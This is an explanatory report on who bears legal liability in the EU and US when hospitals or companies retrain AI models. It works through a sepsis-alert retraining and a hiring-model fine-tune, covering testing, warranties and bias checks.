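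The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A vendor that sells a retraining tool and invites customers to use it may therefore remain liable for the results. It also loses one of the usual defences, that the defect arose only after it supplied the product. This liability gives vendors a good reason to build tests into their tools, but it could also lead some to forbid retraining altogether.

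A hospital that counts as the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This is much harder to prove for a neural network than for a machine with a new wheel and an old brake, because the network's old and new skills share the same weights. The best evidence would come from running the vendor's original model on the same patient's image. If the retrained model missed a collapsed lung and the original misses it too, the retraining probably didn't cause the error. A hospital can run this test in minutes if it tuned a separate adapter and kept it, but can't run it at all if it overwrote the original weights without keeping a copy.

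A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including records, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the directive, but it can settle which company finally pays. If the vendor and the hospital are both liable, the patient can normally claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

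### Negligence, warranties and contracts in the US

ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes liability as unresolved when an adaptive medical algorithm causes harm in the US. The general principles are older than AI. A patient who sues a hospital for negligence generally has to show that it owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused an injury. In 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand expressed the failure as an inequality:

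*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a regression test costs $5,000, and an untested update has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million injury that the test would have prevented. The expected loss is $20,000, four times the cost of the test, so skipping it looks careless. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and nobody knows the true chance that an update will cause harm. But skipping a test becomes harder to defend as the test gets cheaper and better known.

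Cases about altered machines suggest how a court might treat the vendor. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a danger the employer's change created. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the same court held that a maker may still have to warn about the dangers of changes it can foresee.

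Software vendors could use the first case against hospitals that retrain models without permission. That argument would be harder for a vendor that sells a retraining tool, because it built the product for customers to change. The vendor would also have trouble claiming that it couldn't foresee the change, so a clear warning that retraining can make a model lose skills is important. Neither case involved software, and other states' courts may reason differently.

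Contracts often determine who ultimately bears the loss. A vendor may warrant that its software will perform as described but exclude any version the customer has modified. A hospital that trains a small adapter could then lose warranty protection for the whole product. The contract may also cap what the vendor pays. If the cap is one year's fee of $100,000 and a patient wins $2 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most 5% of that from the vendor, even if the vendor's tool caused most of the harm.

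Before signing a contract, a hospital should find out which changes the warranty allows and whether the vendor will test an adapter on its private test set. It should also ask for the warranty to resume once staff remove an adapter, since removal restores the vendor's model exactly. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small rural hospital will probably have to accept the standard contract and should then be much more cautious about retraining.

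### Whether hospitals can govern local changes

All these rules depend on someone at the hospital being able to test a changed model and document the result. Surveys suggest that many hospitals would struggle to do this. In a study of 2,425 US hospitals that answered a 2023 survey, summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% (about 40% of all hospitals in the study) had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and fewer than half had checked for bias.

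Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local checks were more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems, or had built their own models. The hospitals most likely to have unusual patients and little money may therefore be the least able to tell whether an update has worked.

More recent figures from the US government's health IT office (ONC, 2025) are somewhat better. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, up from 66% a year earlier, and most had evaluated their models for both accuracy and bias. The difference from the earlier study may come from the later year or from how each analysis counted hospitals that had evaluated only some of their models. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI.

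These surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes whether it ran a full study or only compared a few alerts with patients' charts. They also cover models in general, mostly those that vendors supply. Checking a local update is harder because the hospital has to compare two versions and look for lost skills as well as gains.

Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, is more pessimistic. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes his warning that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the survey answers, though they could both be right if most hospitals' checks fall well short of proper validation. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the hospital association also cited shortages of infrastructure and resources in comments to the FDA. The association has an interest in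 lighter duties for its members, but the survey results are consistent with its claim.

Hospitals without specialists to test model updates could share a regional team. One team could serve ten small hospitals, with each paying a tenth of the cost. In the EU, the ban on transferring in-house devices would limit how far the hospitals could share models, but they could still share test methods and the specialists' time.

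### A hospital that retunes a sepsis alert

Suppose a vendor's alert model catches 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses complain about false alarms, so the hospital retrains the model on two years of its own records. False alarms fall by a third, but the new version catches only 70 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and one of the ten extra patients it misses dies.

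In the US, the first step is to establish whether the alert is a medical device, because the law excludes some software that only supports a doctor's decision. The FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026 and dropped a line about time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains why this change does not free urgent alerts from regulation. The FDA still gives software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours as an example of a device, and the training organisation CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. The hospital should therefore assume that device rules apply.

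Its legal position then depends on how it made the change.

| What the hospital did | Likely position in the US | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the threshold within a range the vendor had tested | Ordinary use of the device | Ordinary use of the device |
| Used the vendor's tool under an authorised or pre-assessed plan | The vendor must ensure that the update follows the plan | The vendor probably remains liable as manufacturer |
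| Retrained the model without the vendor's consent | The hospital may count as a remanufacturer | The hospital probably has a manufacturer's duties, and must meet the in-house conditions |

A sensible plan would have stopped this update. If the protocol required the new version to catch at least as many cases as the old one, 70 out of 100 would clearly fail, and the old model should have stayed in service. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, because tired nurses may start to ignore alerts, but someone has to decide openly how many missed cases that benefit is worth.

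If the hospital acted alone, the family's lawyers would ask whether it had compared the two versions on the same patients. They might also ask whether anyone had noticed that the old alerts had changed the outcomes in the training records. A hospital that had tested the model, seen its performance drop and released it anyway would need a good medical reason, and one that had never tested it would be in a worse position.

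In the EU, the family could use the new liability rules if the retrained alert went into service after 8 December 2026. The hospital might argue that the rules don't cover it because it doesn't act commercially, which would be easier for a public hospital to argue than a private one. The AI Act's high-risk rules would add duties from August 2028. It is unclear how those rules treat in-house devices, because the Act counts a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, and in-house devices don't need that assessment.

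The hospital could have tried raising the threshold first. If a higher setting within the vendor's tested range had cut false alarms by a fifth and still caught 78 cases, the hospital would have gained most of the benefit without any of these legal problems.

### A company that tunes an open model for hiring

Suppose a company in Germany fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 old job applications, each about 1,000 tokens long and tagged "hired" or "rejected". That is 10 million tokens in total, which makes the tuning the same size as in the compute example, so the company doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model.

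A company that builds a hiring system for its own use from a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, which lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. It is probably the provider under the Act's ordinary definition. If it had instead bought a general chatbot and turned it into a hiring tool, Article 25 would make it the provider. From 2 December 2027, the company would have to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and let people override the results. The model's developer may owe the company little help, especially if the licence forbids high-risk uses.

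The weak point is the training data, because the tags record whom managers hired rather than who would have done the job well. The model can therefore learn the managers' preferences along with the skills they were looking for. If the tuned model shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women with similar qualifications, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. A long-standing US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The company should make this comparison before it uses the model, and do the same for age and ethnicity where the law lets it collect the data.

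The Product Liability Directive would be of little use to a rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not missing out on a job. The applicant would normally have to rely on discrimination law, under which the employer is responsible for its own decisions whether or not it used a model to help make them.

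In the US, a software vendor may also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for many employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that the software company had acted as the employers' agent. This early ruling did not decide whether the company had discriminated. A company that tunes an open model itself has no such vendor to share the blame. It chose the training data, set the purpose and made the decisions, so an applicant would have only that company to sue.
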